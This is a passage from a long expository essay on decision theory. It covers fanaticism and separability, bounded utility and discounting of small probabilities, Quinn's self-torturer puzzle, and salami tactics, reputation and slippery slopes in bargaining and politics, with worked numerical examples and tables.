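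This objection relies on separability, the principle that adding the same background to two prospects does not change which is better. (McClennen's principle of the same name is about plans.) Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* tests the argument, and Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) uses Russell's results to defend people who reject recklessness. If value is unbounded, separability conflicts with another plausible principle, stochastic dominance. Under this principle, prospects with the same chances of the same values are equally good, and improving some of those values makes a prospect better.

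Barrett illustrates the conflict with a pointer that is equally likely to land left or right. Ticket L pays 2 on the left, and on the right pays 4, 8, 16 and so on, depending on how long a coin takes to land heads. Ticket R is the same with left and right exchanged. The tickets are equally good, since they give the same chances of the same prizes. But if another copy of L is added to each, the pair containing R is better. Two copies of L pay 4, 8, 16 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while R and L together pay 6, 10, 18 and so on, with the same chances.

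Since reckless theories face this conflict too, Barrett concludes that the argument from separability gives no reason to prefer them. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, maintains that the argument's premises can still be defended. One suggestion is to apply separability only when the background is probabilistically independent of the options. Barrett objects that someone who is unsure about fundamental physics, for instance, cannot treat distant events as independent of local ones. The dispute is unsettled, but the series of redesigned machines does not depend on it.

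### Giving up transitivity

The woman could also accept that each swap is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. She would keep all the judgements that make the case puzzling and would not need to find a swap to refuse. But she would be open to exploitation. *The Lifespan Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) illustrates this with a similar story, developed from an argument by Wei Dai.

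A being called Omega meets someone who has an 80% chance of living for 10 to the power of 10 billion years and will otherwise die within an hour. For a penny, Omega offers to multiply that chance by 0.999999 and replace the lifespan of N years with one of 10ᴺ years. Later swaps are free. After about 2.3 billion swaps, he has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of surviving the hour, and his lifespan if he does is a tower of powers more than two billion tens high. Omega then offers him his original gamble back for another penny. He accepts and, like Alex with his computers, ends up where he began but with less money.

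The prizes grow much faster here than in the devil's series, so a way of valuing life that would stop the dying woman from accepting all the devil's swaps may not stop her from accepting Omega's. Suppose she values a lifespan by its number of digits, so that one year is worth 1, ten years 2 and a hundred years 3. After 998 of the devil's swaps, another would raise the value of success from 999 to 1,000 and multiply its chance by 0.999, so she would gain nothing by it. But Omega's first swap raises the number of digits from about ten billion to about 10 to the power of ten billion, and she would accept it. The diminishing value of extra years is therefore sure to stop her only if their total value has an upper bound. Otherwise, she must treat small probabilities differently.

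If the customer refuses a swap, Omega offers a larger prize for a smaller risk, at one point reducing his chance of winning by only a ten-billionth. Yudkowsky points out that to reject the whole series, "you've got to refuse some particular step along the way".

Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity. But they think it is reasonable to become more confident in rejecting it, because their paradox raises new difficulties only for views that keep it.

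### Which swap to refuse first

Bounded utility, also used as a reply to infinite Dutch books, determines exactly when the woman should stop. Suppose again that t years are worth t/(t+100). After five swaps, she has a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, with an expected utility of 0.99402. A sixth swap would bring a million years but lower her expected utility to 0.99392, so she should refuse it. She should refuse even if the devil offered a trillion years or any other finite number, because every finite lifespan is worth less than 1 and her chance of getting it would be 0.99401, which keeps the expected utility of the sixth swap below 0.99401.

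The 100 in the formula is the lifespan that is worth half the maximum. If it were a million years, she would refuse the tenth swap. It seems harmless that her stopping point depends on this number when she is choosing only for herself, because the formula describes how much she wants a long life. She would also lose very little by stopping one swap too late.

A bound on the value of other people's lives is harder to justify. In an example from Barrett, someone is almost sure the world contains 10¹⁰ happy people, but she gives a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance to being alone. One option adds 10⁶⁰ happy people if the world is crowded, and the other adds a single person if she is alone. If 10¹⁰ lives already come close enough to the bound, the second option is better. Someone who adopted a bound to avoid chasing tiny chances of huge gains would then give up the near-certain addition of 10⁶⁰ people for a tiny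 chance of adding one.

The other approach is to ignore tiny probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. Barrett lists several suggested thresholds, which lead to very different stopping points in the devil's series:

| Who suggested it | Probabilities to ignore | First swap to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1777 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 9,206th |
| Condorcet, 1785 | Below 1 in 144,768 | 11,877th |
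| Monton, 2019 | Below 1 in 2 quadrillion | 35,215th |

Ignoring every outcome whose probability is below the threshold does not work, because one can divide any outcome into many finer ones, each improbable enough to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas formulate a better version, *tail discounting*. It sets aside the best and worst extremes of a prospect, up to a fixed probability at each end, and uses them only to break ties.

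Tail discounting gives the dying woman very little protection. With Buffon's threshold, she still takes 9,205 swaps, and her ticket then fails about 9,999 times in 10,000. She could make survival likely by ignoring any probability below one half, but then she would also ignore most of the risks that sensible people insure against. The exact threshold also matters a great deal, because stopping one swap earlier means giving up nine-tenths of the years. And if a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives fell just below the threshold, it would be no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one life.

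Barrett replies that the threshold is vague, like the number of grains needed to make a heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that one grain is a heap. Likewise, no single swap seems to make a chance negligible, although a chance of 2 in 10²² clearly is. This explains well why every proposed stopping point looks arbitrary. It helps the woman less when the devil asks for a yes or a no, because she still has to stop somewhere. With a vague threshold, she is left to do what one commenter on Yudkowsky's post advised, which is to refuse some arbitrary step.

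### When ignoring small risks leads to ruin

Barrett leans towards another version, which ignores small chances of making a very large *difference* to what would happen anyway. This version handles the distant galaxy case well, because a stranger's rescue attempt makes no difference to the comparison. But it can lead an agent into a ruinous series of trades.

Suppose she ignores any chance of 5% or less, a figure Barrett uses only to keep the example simple. She has $1,000,000 for certain. A dealer offers her $50 to take a 5% risk of losing the million, and she accepts because she ignores the risk. He then offers another $50 to lower her chance of keeping the million from 95% to 90%, and she accepts again. Barrett stops there, but after twenty such trades she would have $1,000 for certain and no chance of the million. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it would take 10,000 trades to eliminate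 her chance of the million.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney identifies a general conflict between four very plausible principles and the claim that some improvement to every possible outcome always outweighs a small enough shift of probability from one outcome to another, however far apart the two are. The four principles are that every outcome could be better, that every outcome could be worse, that a better outcome for certain is better than a worse one for certain, and that "better than" is never cyclic. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, likewise argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts like those of reckless theories or to cyclic preferences.

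Barrett answers that reckless agents can be exploited too, as when Lin paid for a taxi to swap one St Petersburg ticket for another. But Lin's loss requires a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes, whereas the dealer needs only twenty modest trades. An agent facing the dealer can protect herself by comparing each new offer with the million she had at the start, rather than with what she holds now. The second trade would then raise her total risk of losing the million to 10%, which is above her threshold, so she would refuse it.

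## Long finite series of steps too small to notice

The dealer's trades ruin an agent who ignores small risks. Small pains can add up in the same way, even when no step involves a gamble. The best-known case is the self-torturer, from Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990).

The self-torturer wears a portable medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from each setting to the next that he cannot feel the difference. At the start of each week he may try out and compare settings. The dial then returns to where it was, and he may leave it there or advance it by one. Each advance earns him $10,000 and is permanent. If he advances every week, he reaches the last setting after about nineteen years with $10 million, in such pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0.

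According to *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), a reprint of Quinn's article, most people resemble the self-torturer in some way. For example, they like to eat but also care about their appearance. The University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) applies the puzzle to climate policy. It argues that judging each policy in isolation is a mistake, even though a single policy, such as a slightly higher British tax on flights, could put some people out of work and make a negligible difference to the climate.

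The argument for always advancing is short:

1. No single advance makes him feel any worse.
2. If an advance makes him feel no worse, the $10,000 makes it worth taking.
3. So every advance is worth taking.

Every advance would then be favourable given the past. If his preferences were also transitive, he would prefer the last setting to the first, but he does not. So either some advance is not worth taking or his preferences are not transitive. Quinn thinks his preferences are intransitive but natural for someone in his situation.

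### Whether every step can feel the same

The first premise cannot be true of all thousand advances. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) argue in *Self torture and group beneficence* that this is Quinn's mistake. They imagine the wearer trying the settings in various orders, describing the pain each time, and then checking how often she used each description at each setting. Since settings 0 and 1,000 feel very different, these frequencies must change somewhere between them. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, illustrate the argument with a wearer who calls one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one up 4% of the time. She should therefore expect slightly more pain at the higher setting.

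This doesn't require unlimited powers of discrimination. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2006), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, compare the wearer, whom they call Alice, with a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. If the voltage rises slowly enough, most increases leave the reading unchanged, but one of them changes it from 0 to 1.

Two settings can also feel identical when Alice switches between them, yet differ in a way that she can detect by comparing each with 0. Suppose that when she switches between 750 and 751, she reports "very great pain" half the time at each. When she comes straight from 0, she reports it 49% of the time at 750 and 51% of the time at 751.

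Quinn wanted a case in which even indirect comparisons would reveal no difference between adjacent settings. Tenenbaum and Raffman defend the puzzle but show that this version is impossible. If 0 feels the same as 1, and no comparison with another setting reveals a difference between 1 and 2, then 0 must also feel the same as 2. By repeating this reasoning, we reach the conclusion that 0 feels the same as 1,000.

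They also object that the wearer may care only about how she feels now, so her descriptions at other times don't matter to her. This objection seems weak for someone who will wear the device for life, since most of her pain lies at other times. But the puzzle doesn't depend on the first premise, because $10,000 seems ample compensation even if an advance makes her very slightly worse off.

### Where a total-value calculation stops

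Suppose one unit of discomfort is the smallest difference the self-torturer can feel when he compares two settings directly. Each advance adds a tenth of a unit, so he can feel the difference only between settings at least ten advances apart. Suppose also that every dollar is worth the same to him, and that the discomfort of living at setting n is as bad for him as losing $20n². The value of stopping at n is then 10,000n − 20n² dollars.

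| Setting | Discomfort in units | Money received | Cost of the discomfort | Total value | Effect of one more advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | +$9,980 |
| 100 | 10 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 | +$5,980 |
| 250 | 25 | $2,500,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 | −$20 |
| 400 | 40 | $4,000,000 | $3,200,000 | $800,000 | −$6,020 |
| 500 | 50 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $0 | −$10,020 |
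| 1,000 | 100 | $10,000,000 | $20,000,000 | −$10,000,000 | – |

The advance from 249 to 250 costs him $9,980 in discomfort and the next one costs $10,020, so he should stop at 250.

Comparing one setting with the next misses this point. At 250, as at 0 and 999, he notices an extra $10,000 and no extra discomfort. Each time he leaves out a cost, which grows from $20 for the first advance to $39,980 for the last and totals $20 million. If he compared settings ten apart, he would feel the difference in discomfort. Moving from 240 to 250 gains him $2,000 overall, and moving from 250 to 260 loses him $2,000.

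Any cost figures that fit the story make at least one of the later advances a bad bargain. This answers an objection that Quinn's defenders could raise, that the formula simply assumes that the later advances are bad bargains. If the last 750 advances together do more than $7.5 million worth of harm, they do more than $10,000 worth on average, so at least one of them must do more harm than its $10,000 payment is worth. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, points out that economists reason the same way about pollution. Some pollution may be worth allowing for what it makes possible, but only until one more unit would do more harm than good.

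### Judging by similarity

According to Voorhoeve and Binmore, each advance looks like a bargain because people often simplify a choice by ignoring any respect in which the options are nearly alike. Amos Tversky and Ariel Rubinstein studied this habit. Alice finds the pain at the two settings similar, so she decides by the money without considering whether $10,000 is worth the extra pain.

This habit can produce a cycle like Jay's preferences among three jobs. Suppose an employer scores job applicants for intelligence and experience:

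| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

An employer compares job candidates X, Y and Z on intelligence and experience. He ignores differences of one point, and goes by intelligence when two candidates differ by more than that on both. He then prefers X to Y and Y to Z for their experience, but Z to X for intelligence. Tversky got experimental subjects to choose in cycles like this. When they learned what they had done, they typically thought they had made a mistake somewhere.

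Voorhoeve and Binmore don't condemn the habit in general, since it saves effort and is rarely exploited. They recommend that Alice compare each setting with 0. She might need to be given $60,000 at 0 to be as well off as at setting 11 with its money, but be willing to pay $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to setting 749. Setting 11 would then be better than 749. Because this method gives every setting a dollar value, the ranking is transitive. She should consider the settings in an order that keeps successive ones far apart, then repeat the exercise with 1,000 as the baseline and reconsider any answers that conflict.

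Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that Tversky's subjects could see their mistake, whereas people who think about the self-torturer often don't know which preference to change. They also ask what would make any of these preferences mistaken, since no further fact determines how much money the pain is worth. The baseline method largely answers the first point. On the second, Alice's judgements about settings far apart are also her own preferences, and they deserve more weight because she takes the pain into account when she makes them.

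### A plan to stop, or a vague project

Quinn advises choosing an acceptable stopping point in advance and keeping to it, which is a form of resolute choice. Chrisoula Andreou explains in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* that the standard theory of instrumental rationality prohibits this. At every setting before the last, the self-torturer prefers to stop one setting later and is able to do so, and under the theory he may not forgo something he prefers all things considered. Portmore argues in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that even if advancing always satisfied the self-torturer's preferences best, it would not follow that he always ought to advance.

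Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the self-torturer needs a plan. Suppose he plans to stop at setting 25 but goes on to 26 and stops there. He has more money and no noticeable extra pain, so it is hard to call him irrational. Bratman replies that someone who abandons the plan can expect to continue all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a rational agent has good reason to expect that he will stop before the pain becomes unacceptable.

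They explain his situation with what they call vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion. Someone writing a book must spend many hours on it, but no particular minute is necessary. She can read one more newspaper article and still finish, though she will never finish if she always reads one more. By contrast, someone who has to buy milk on the way home and has passed six of the seven shops must stop at the seventh.

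On this view, a vague project requires a person to do enough over time and permits her to work on it even when she would prefer to do something else. She can fail to do enough even if none of her choices is irrational on its own. The self-torturer has two such projects, living relatively free of pain and having enough money. The first permits him to refuse an advance that he prefers at that moment, and the second requires him to accept some advances. He is rational if he ends with an acceptable combination of pain and money.

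Their account also fits an intuition they call Non-Segmentation, which says that the self-torturer must stop somewhere in the series but may accept any one of its offers if it comes alone. They imagine Barry, who already has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at which he should have stopped the dial. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will imperceptibly worsen his pain, and it seems reasonable for him to accept.

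They think ordinary decision theory also has implausible implications for a smoker. Suppose every cigarette gives her the same pleasure and has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each choice is then like the last, so if her preferences are stable, the theory implies that she should either always smoke or never smoke. Yet it seems rational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.

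The example is less damaging to ordinary theory than it looks. If each cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer, smoking 200,000 of them brings the risk to about 86%. If the pleasures simply add up, someone who would rather never smoke than smoke that many must also judge a single cigarette not worth its risk. Under ordinary theory, smoking ten cigarettes is then a mistake, but a tiny one, with a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the first few give her more pleasure than later ones, smoking only those can be rational.

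*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether vague projects exist. An interest in avoiding pain is graded, since less pain is better at every level, and a writer normally wants a better book, not one that reaches some vague standard. The requirement also does little to help the self-torturer, because it never forbids a particular advance, just as the norm against taking infinitely many pieces of apple never forbids taking a particular piece. But his position is worse than Eve's, because he cannot go back once he is in agony.

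### A best point with blurred edges

In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson (2016) defends ordinary decision theory by treating the puzzle as a version of the paradox of the heap. In an example from Richard Tuck, a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that marks a path, by nightfall. No single stone seems to make the difference between a cairn and a smaller pile, so he never seems to have a reason to start now.

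Elson first considers a precise version of the case, in which a cairn needs exactly 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour to move, and the shepherd has ten hours. The shepherd should rest for two and a half hours and then start. If "cairn" is vague, the right moment to start is vague too, but it is still false that he always does better by waiting.

Tenenbaum and Raffman had denied that the self-torturer faces this paradox, because he weighs pain against money at each step rather than looking for the last bearable pain. Elson replies that "this advance is worth the money" can be vague in the same way as "cairn". Early advances are clearly worth it and late ones clearly are not, but there is a zone in between where it is either unknowable or indeterminate which setting is best. The self-torturer should stop somewhere in that zone, where no setting is clearly better than another.

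In the worked example, suppose his preferences don't settle whether the discomfort of setting n costs him $18n² or $22n². The best stopping point is 278 if it costs $18n² and 227 if it costs $22n². If he stops at 250, he loses less than $14,000 either way, out of a possible gain of more than $1.1 million. An arbitrary choice therefore does little harm here, unlike in the devil's series.

In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum still denies that there must be a precise last moment at which someone baking can stop listening to the radio without compromising the result.

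Andreou accepts that cyclic preferences can be rational and looks elsewhere for the self-torturer's mistake. *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* calls it very misleading to say that the puzzle is about rational choices leading him to something worse than his starting point. In Andreou's book *Choosing Well* (2023), as Budolfson describes it, the self-torturer prefers some settings to others and also sorts them into categories such as "terrible" and "fantastic". Whatever setting he ends with, he will prefer some other, but he can avoid ending in a worse category than necessary.

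Budolfson points out that an ordinary ranking with a best setting would explain these categories just as well, since the fantastic settings are those near the best one. But he also presents a difficult case for this ranking, in which someone begins at the best setting, knows that it is best, and may advance once for $10,000. Taking the money can still seem rational, because the loss appears insignificant and the gain does not. Elson leaves a related question open. Pain is bad only because it feels bad, so it is hard to see what could justify refusing the money if an advance really made no difference to how the person felt.

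In practice, Budolfson advises the self-torturer to keep advancing until he can tell that he has passed the best setting, and then stop. Briefly trying a setting cannot show him what it would be like to live with that pain and that much money. This is good advice in the worked example, because going ten settings too far costs only $2,000. The advice is riskier if the pain worsens quickly. In a model Elson uses, the pain gets about a third worse with each advance. The total value peaks at setting 10, and by setting 16 he is worse off than at the start.

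### What a last step makes possible

Eve and the self-torturer both seem to have a good reason to take every step, and both can foresee where that leads. But Eve's comparisons are all correct, and no single piece accounts for her loss. The self-torturer's loss is spread over his advances. In the worked example, each of the 750 advances after the 250th makes him worse off, so he can avoid the loss by valuing them correctly, without binding himself.

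He can even stop in the right place without correcting his preferences, because the series has a last step from which he can reason backwards. Suppose he ignores any difference in discomfort of less than one unit, but ranks settings ten or more apart by their total value. He knows that the dial ends at 1,000, and he predicts his own choices:

1. From any setting between 991 and 999, he would go on to 1,000, because he would feel no difference.
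2. At 990, he would foresee this. Going on would bring him $100,000 and cost him $398,000 in discomfort, so he would stop.
3. From any setting between 981 and 989, he would go on to 990. At 980 he would foresee that and stop, and similarly at 970, 960 and so on down to 250.
4. At 240, going on would take him to 250, which is better, so he would continue. The same is true at every lower setting.

If he starts at 0, he therefore stops at 250. With a different number of settings, he would stop within five settings of 250.

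This agent would also accept a single offer to move from 250 to 251 if he knew that no others would follow. He therefore satisfies Non-Segmentation without any vague projects. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask how the prospect of further offers could be a reason to refuse this one, when he will be free to refuse those too. In this case it is a reason because he expects to accept them.

The self-torturer needs to know about the later offers, however. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets each earlier stage, thinks an accident caused his pain, and never expects another offer. He accepts every time and ends in agony, although each choice seems rational given what he believes. Someone who remembers the start but doesn't know how many offers are coming is in a better position. He cannot reason backwards from the last offer, but he can compare each setting with 0 and stop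 when he finds the total falling.

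## Stepwise concessions to an opponent

The self-torturer gets the same offer every week, and if he refuses it, he keeps what he has. A defender facing an opponent may have neither advantage, because the opponent can choose each new demand based on earlier concessions, and refusing may mean a fight. Each demand is in effect an offer of peace for now in return for a small part of what the defender holds.

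Strategists call a series of such demands salami tactics. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) traces the term back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, slice by slice.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling illustrates the method with a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, then goes a little deeper. Soon his parents are telling him not to swim out of sight.

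The child succeeds because "in the water" is vague, and Schelling thinks most commitments are vague in the same way. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. An opponent can therefore begin with a small intrusion and call it an accident if he meets resistance. If he meets none, he treats the intrusion as a precedent and goes further.

Vagueness is not essential, though. A defender who measures every slice exactly can still have good reason to give up each one.

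### Ten demands

Suppose a defender holds a good worth 1, and a challenger demands a tenth of it at a time. After each demand, the defender either concedes the slice or fights for the whole good. Fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.2, and each side's chance of winning equals its current share. If the defender's share is s, fighting is worth s − 0.2 to him, while conceding leaves him with s − 0.1 if the demands then stop.

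At each step, the agent does better by 0.1 if he concedes than if he fights, so each concession is favourable given those already made. But ten concessions leave him with nothing, whereas fighting at the start was worth 0.8.

The earlier result that a finite series of such offers cannot harm an agent with transitive preferences does not apply here, because it assumed that an agent who rejects an offer keeps what she has. The defender can't keep his share by refusing, and each concession also lowers his chance of winning a later fight. He compares 0.9 with 0.8, then 0.8 with 0.7, and so on, but never compares his present share with his original one. Maass accordingly counts costly retaliation, and an ability to calm fears of further demands, among the conditions that make salami tactics attractive.

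The defender can do better by reasoning backward from the last slice. Suppose that only final holdings matter, that both sides know all the figures, and that the defender fights if fighting and conceding are equally good for him. The challenger would lose 0.2 on average from a fight, so she makes a demand only if she expects him to concede.

1. With 0.1 left, he concedes, because fighting is worth −0.1.
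2. With 0.2 left, conceding one slice would lead to losing the other too. Fighting is worth 0, which is no worse, so he fights. The challenger foresees this and leaves him with 0.2.
3. With 0.3 left, he can safely concede a slice, since he will keep the other two. Fighting is worth only 0.1.
4. With 0.4 left, conceding would take him down to 0.2, and fighting is also worth 0.2, so he fights.

The pattern repeats all the way up:

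| Share before the demand | Value of fighting | Value of conceding if demands then stop | Value of conceding, given what follows | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Fight |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Concede |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Fight |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Concede |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Fight |

He would fight over the first slice, so the challenger never asks for it. If fighting cost slightly less than 0.2, he would strictly prefer to fight in those rows, and the result would not depend on how he breaks ties.

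The result depends on three other assumptions. First, the defender knows which demand would be the last, so he can reason backward from it. Second, the challenger knows what fighting would cost the defender. If it cost him 0.25, the same reasoning would lead him to concede the first slice and fight over the second, so a challenger who was unsure of his costs might well make a first demand. Third, the challenger has to ask for a tenth at a time. Thinner slices change the outcome if the defender also values each further year of peace.

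### Thinner slices

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies two states that repeatedly divide a territory, with no final period. In each period the challenger announces any new division it likes, and the defender accepts it or goes to war. The odds of winning a war depend on the previous division, because the challenger has not yet had time to turn its latest gain into military strength. Each state benefits from its share in every period, and values a benefit in the next period at a fraction δ of the same benefit now.

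If a state's chance of winning equals its share, Fearon finds that the challenger takes a slice of size

c × (1 − δ)²

in each period, where c is the defender's cost of war. The defender gives way every time and eventually loses everything.

Suppose a period is a year and δ is 0.9. Owning the whole territory for ever is then worth 10 times as much as owning it this year, so a war that costs 2 matches the cost of 0.2 in the ten-demand model. The slice is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. A defender with half the territory can compare two plans:

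- Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.
- Conceding the slice and fighting next year is worth 0.48 + 0.9 × (0.48 × 10 − 2) = 3.

Delaying the war for a year saves the defender exactly as much as the slice is worth, so it concedes. Next year it faces the same choice with a slightly smaller share. After fifteen years it has 0.2 left. Fighting for that is worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0, so it gives up the rest without a war.

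The defender hasn't made a mistake, because its shrinking shares over those fifteen years are together worth 3, as much as fighting at the start. Keeping half the territory for ever would be worth 5, but the challenger cannot be trusted to stop there, and the defender cannot credibly threaten war over such a small slice.

Salami tactics can also stop short of eliminating the defender. Suppose a state's chance of winning is 0.25 plus half its share, so that even a small state can defend itself fairly well. With the same costs, the concessions approach a division in which the defender keeps a tenth. It would then have a 30% chance of winning a war, so after subtracting its cost of 0.2, fighting would be worth 0.1, the same as the share it holds. Fearon calls such conditions defence-dominant. Under offence dominance, where small gains in territory near an equal division greatly improve the odds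 of winning, the state favoured at the start eliminates or nearly eliminates the other.

Fearon also considers territory that comes only in fixed pieces. A sufficiently patient defender then refuses to give up even one piece, because it would suffer the loss in every later period. The division stays as it is unless the challenger would rather fight than live with its present share, in which case war breaks out. War can also break out over a small piece of strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights, if controlling it greatly changes the military odds. Both sides might prefer a limited concession to war, but the stronger side cannot commit to making no further demands.

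### Not knowing where the demands will stop

In the ten-demand model, the defender knows that the challenger will take everything she can get. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, considers a declining state that is unsure how much a rising state wants, as Britain was in the 1930s. The declining state prefers to satisfy the rising state's aims if they are limited, but if they are unlimited, it prefers to fight soon, while it is still strong. Standing firm early improves its chances in a war but makes an unnecessary war more likely. Powell finds that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

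The figures from the ten-demand model show why this can be reasonable. Suppose the challenger either wants a single slice or will go on making demands even if they lead to a fight. The defender's credence that she wants only one is q. Fighting at once is worth 0.8. If he concedes the first slice and fights over any second one, he can expect

0.9q + 0.7(1 − q),

which is more than 0.8 if q is above 1/2. With q at 0.8, it is 0.86. In effect he pays for information about her aims by entering any later war with a smaller share.

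A defender who thinks each demand is probably the last will concede all ten slices. Like Jacob with his bets, he should notice that his predictions keep failing. Each new demand is evidence that the challenger's aims are larger than the defender supposed, so a concession that was sensible at the first demand may be a mistake at the fourth.

This kind of waiting is much riskier if a single concession greatly shifts the balance of power. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power are a common cause of preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis.

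### The chain store and its reputation

A concession can also harm the defender without weakening him, by changing what others expect of him. The economist Reinhard Selten's chain store paradox (1978) concerns a firm with branches in 20 towns. A potential competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a rival shop. If he stays out, he gets 1 and the firm gets 5. If he enters, the firm can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

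In the last town, the firm has no later competitors to frighten, so it shares the market, and the competitor enters because he knows this. A price war in the 19th town therefore wouldn't keep anyone out of the 20th, so the firm shares the 19th market too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town. Every competitor enters, and the firm earns 40.

Yet a firm that seemed ready to fight in the first 17 towns could keep those competitors out and earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Selten thought that well-informed people would not follow the backward argument, and attributed this to the limits of human rationality.

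Backward reasoning implies that the defender in the ten-demand model should fight over the first slice, but that the firm should give way everywhere. The results differ because a concession reduced the defender's chance of winning later, whereas the firm is equally strong in every town. If everyone knows the firm's payoffs, sharing one market has no effect on the others, much as in Eve's no-influence case.

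Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show that a slight doubt about the firm's payoffs is enough to make its conduct in one town affect what competitors expect in the others. Suppose the competitors have a credence of 1/10 that the firm enjoys price wars. An ordinary firm can exploit this doubt by starting a price war, because sharing a market even once would prove that it is ordinary.

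In their solution, when n towns remain, a competitor stays out if his credence that the firm enjoys fighting is above 1/2ⁿ. A credence of one in ten is between 1/16 and 1/8, so competitors stay out until only three towns remain. The firm can expect to earn 91. If a competitor did enter the first town, sharing the market would bring the firm 2 there and 2 in every later town, or 40 in all. A price war would bring it nothing there but an expected 86 from the other 19 towns.

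The firm therefore has a reason to fight over a market that isn't worth fighting for on its own. Even if the competitors' initial credence were only 1 in 1,000, the first 11 would stay out. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposes a more general correction, assigning a probability to every later choice and reasoning backward from those probabilities. This resembles the advice that Donald should consider which deals he will accept later.

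A defender can discourage demands without fighting over every one. Schelling suggests that a defender who can't get a reputation for always honouring a vague commitment may be helped by a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. In the ten-demand model, the challenger gains 0.1 from a demand if the defender concedes and loses 0.2 on average if he fights. She should therefore make no demands if she thinks the chance of a fight is above one in three each time. It is hard for the defender to convince her of this, because each time he would rather concede one slice than fight if no further demands followed.

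Treisman (2004) argues in *Rational Appeasement* that a state can also do better by conceding than by defending its reputation, because fighting one challenger uses up resources it may need against the next. In Treisman's model, a central power faces two local challengers in turn. If its resources are limited, a war with the first can weaken it so much that the second attacks, whereas conceding to the first may leave it strong enough to deter the second. Treisman argues that selective concessions slowed the break-up of the British Empire, while Spain under Philip IV hastened its decline by fighting for its reputation. A concession is also poor evidence of weakness if even resolute states would concede in the same position.

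### How one grant makes the next likelier

In politics, the people who grant a first request often have no control over the second. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as a situation in which decision A, which someone may find appealing, materially increases the probability that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. Volokh's main example is whether registering guns could lead to confiscating them. It might do so in several ways:

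- Registration lowers the cost of confiscation, because the government then knows which houses to search.
- It may trigger another legal rule. In the United States, searching every house for guns would be unconstitutional, but a register might provide legal grounds for searching the houses of registered owners.
- It may change attitudes, if people come to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants.
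- Voters may ignore registration as a small change, and then ignore each further small change too.
- It may change who has political power. If registration is a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, and fewer voters will then oppose confiscation.
- It may create political momentum, if legislators conclude from the first vote that the gun lobby is weaker than they thought.

Volokh finds only the first two fairly plausible in this case, but others may matter more in other cases. An imaginary example shows how political power could shift. Half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favour it by 75% to 25%. The ban fails, with 52.5% against. A costly training requirement then gradually reduces gun owners to 40% of voters. Opposition falls to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 25% = 47%, and the ban passes, although neither group has changed its views.

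A majority can also go down a slope without any change in its members. Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank no controls, registration and confiscation as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registration | No controls | Confiscation |
| 2 | No controls | Confiscation | Registration |
| 3 | Confiscation | Registration | No controls |

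Two-thirds prefer registration to no controls, and two-thirds prefer confiscation to registration. But two-thirds prefer no controls to confiscation, so the voters would have rejected confiscation at the start. The majority's preferences form a cycle like Alex's over computers, even though each voter's preferences are transitive. This is possible because the second group prefers both extremes to the compromise. Volokh calls such preferences multi-peaked and argues that, without them, slippery slopes are unlikely if voters are fully rational and have unlimited time for politics.

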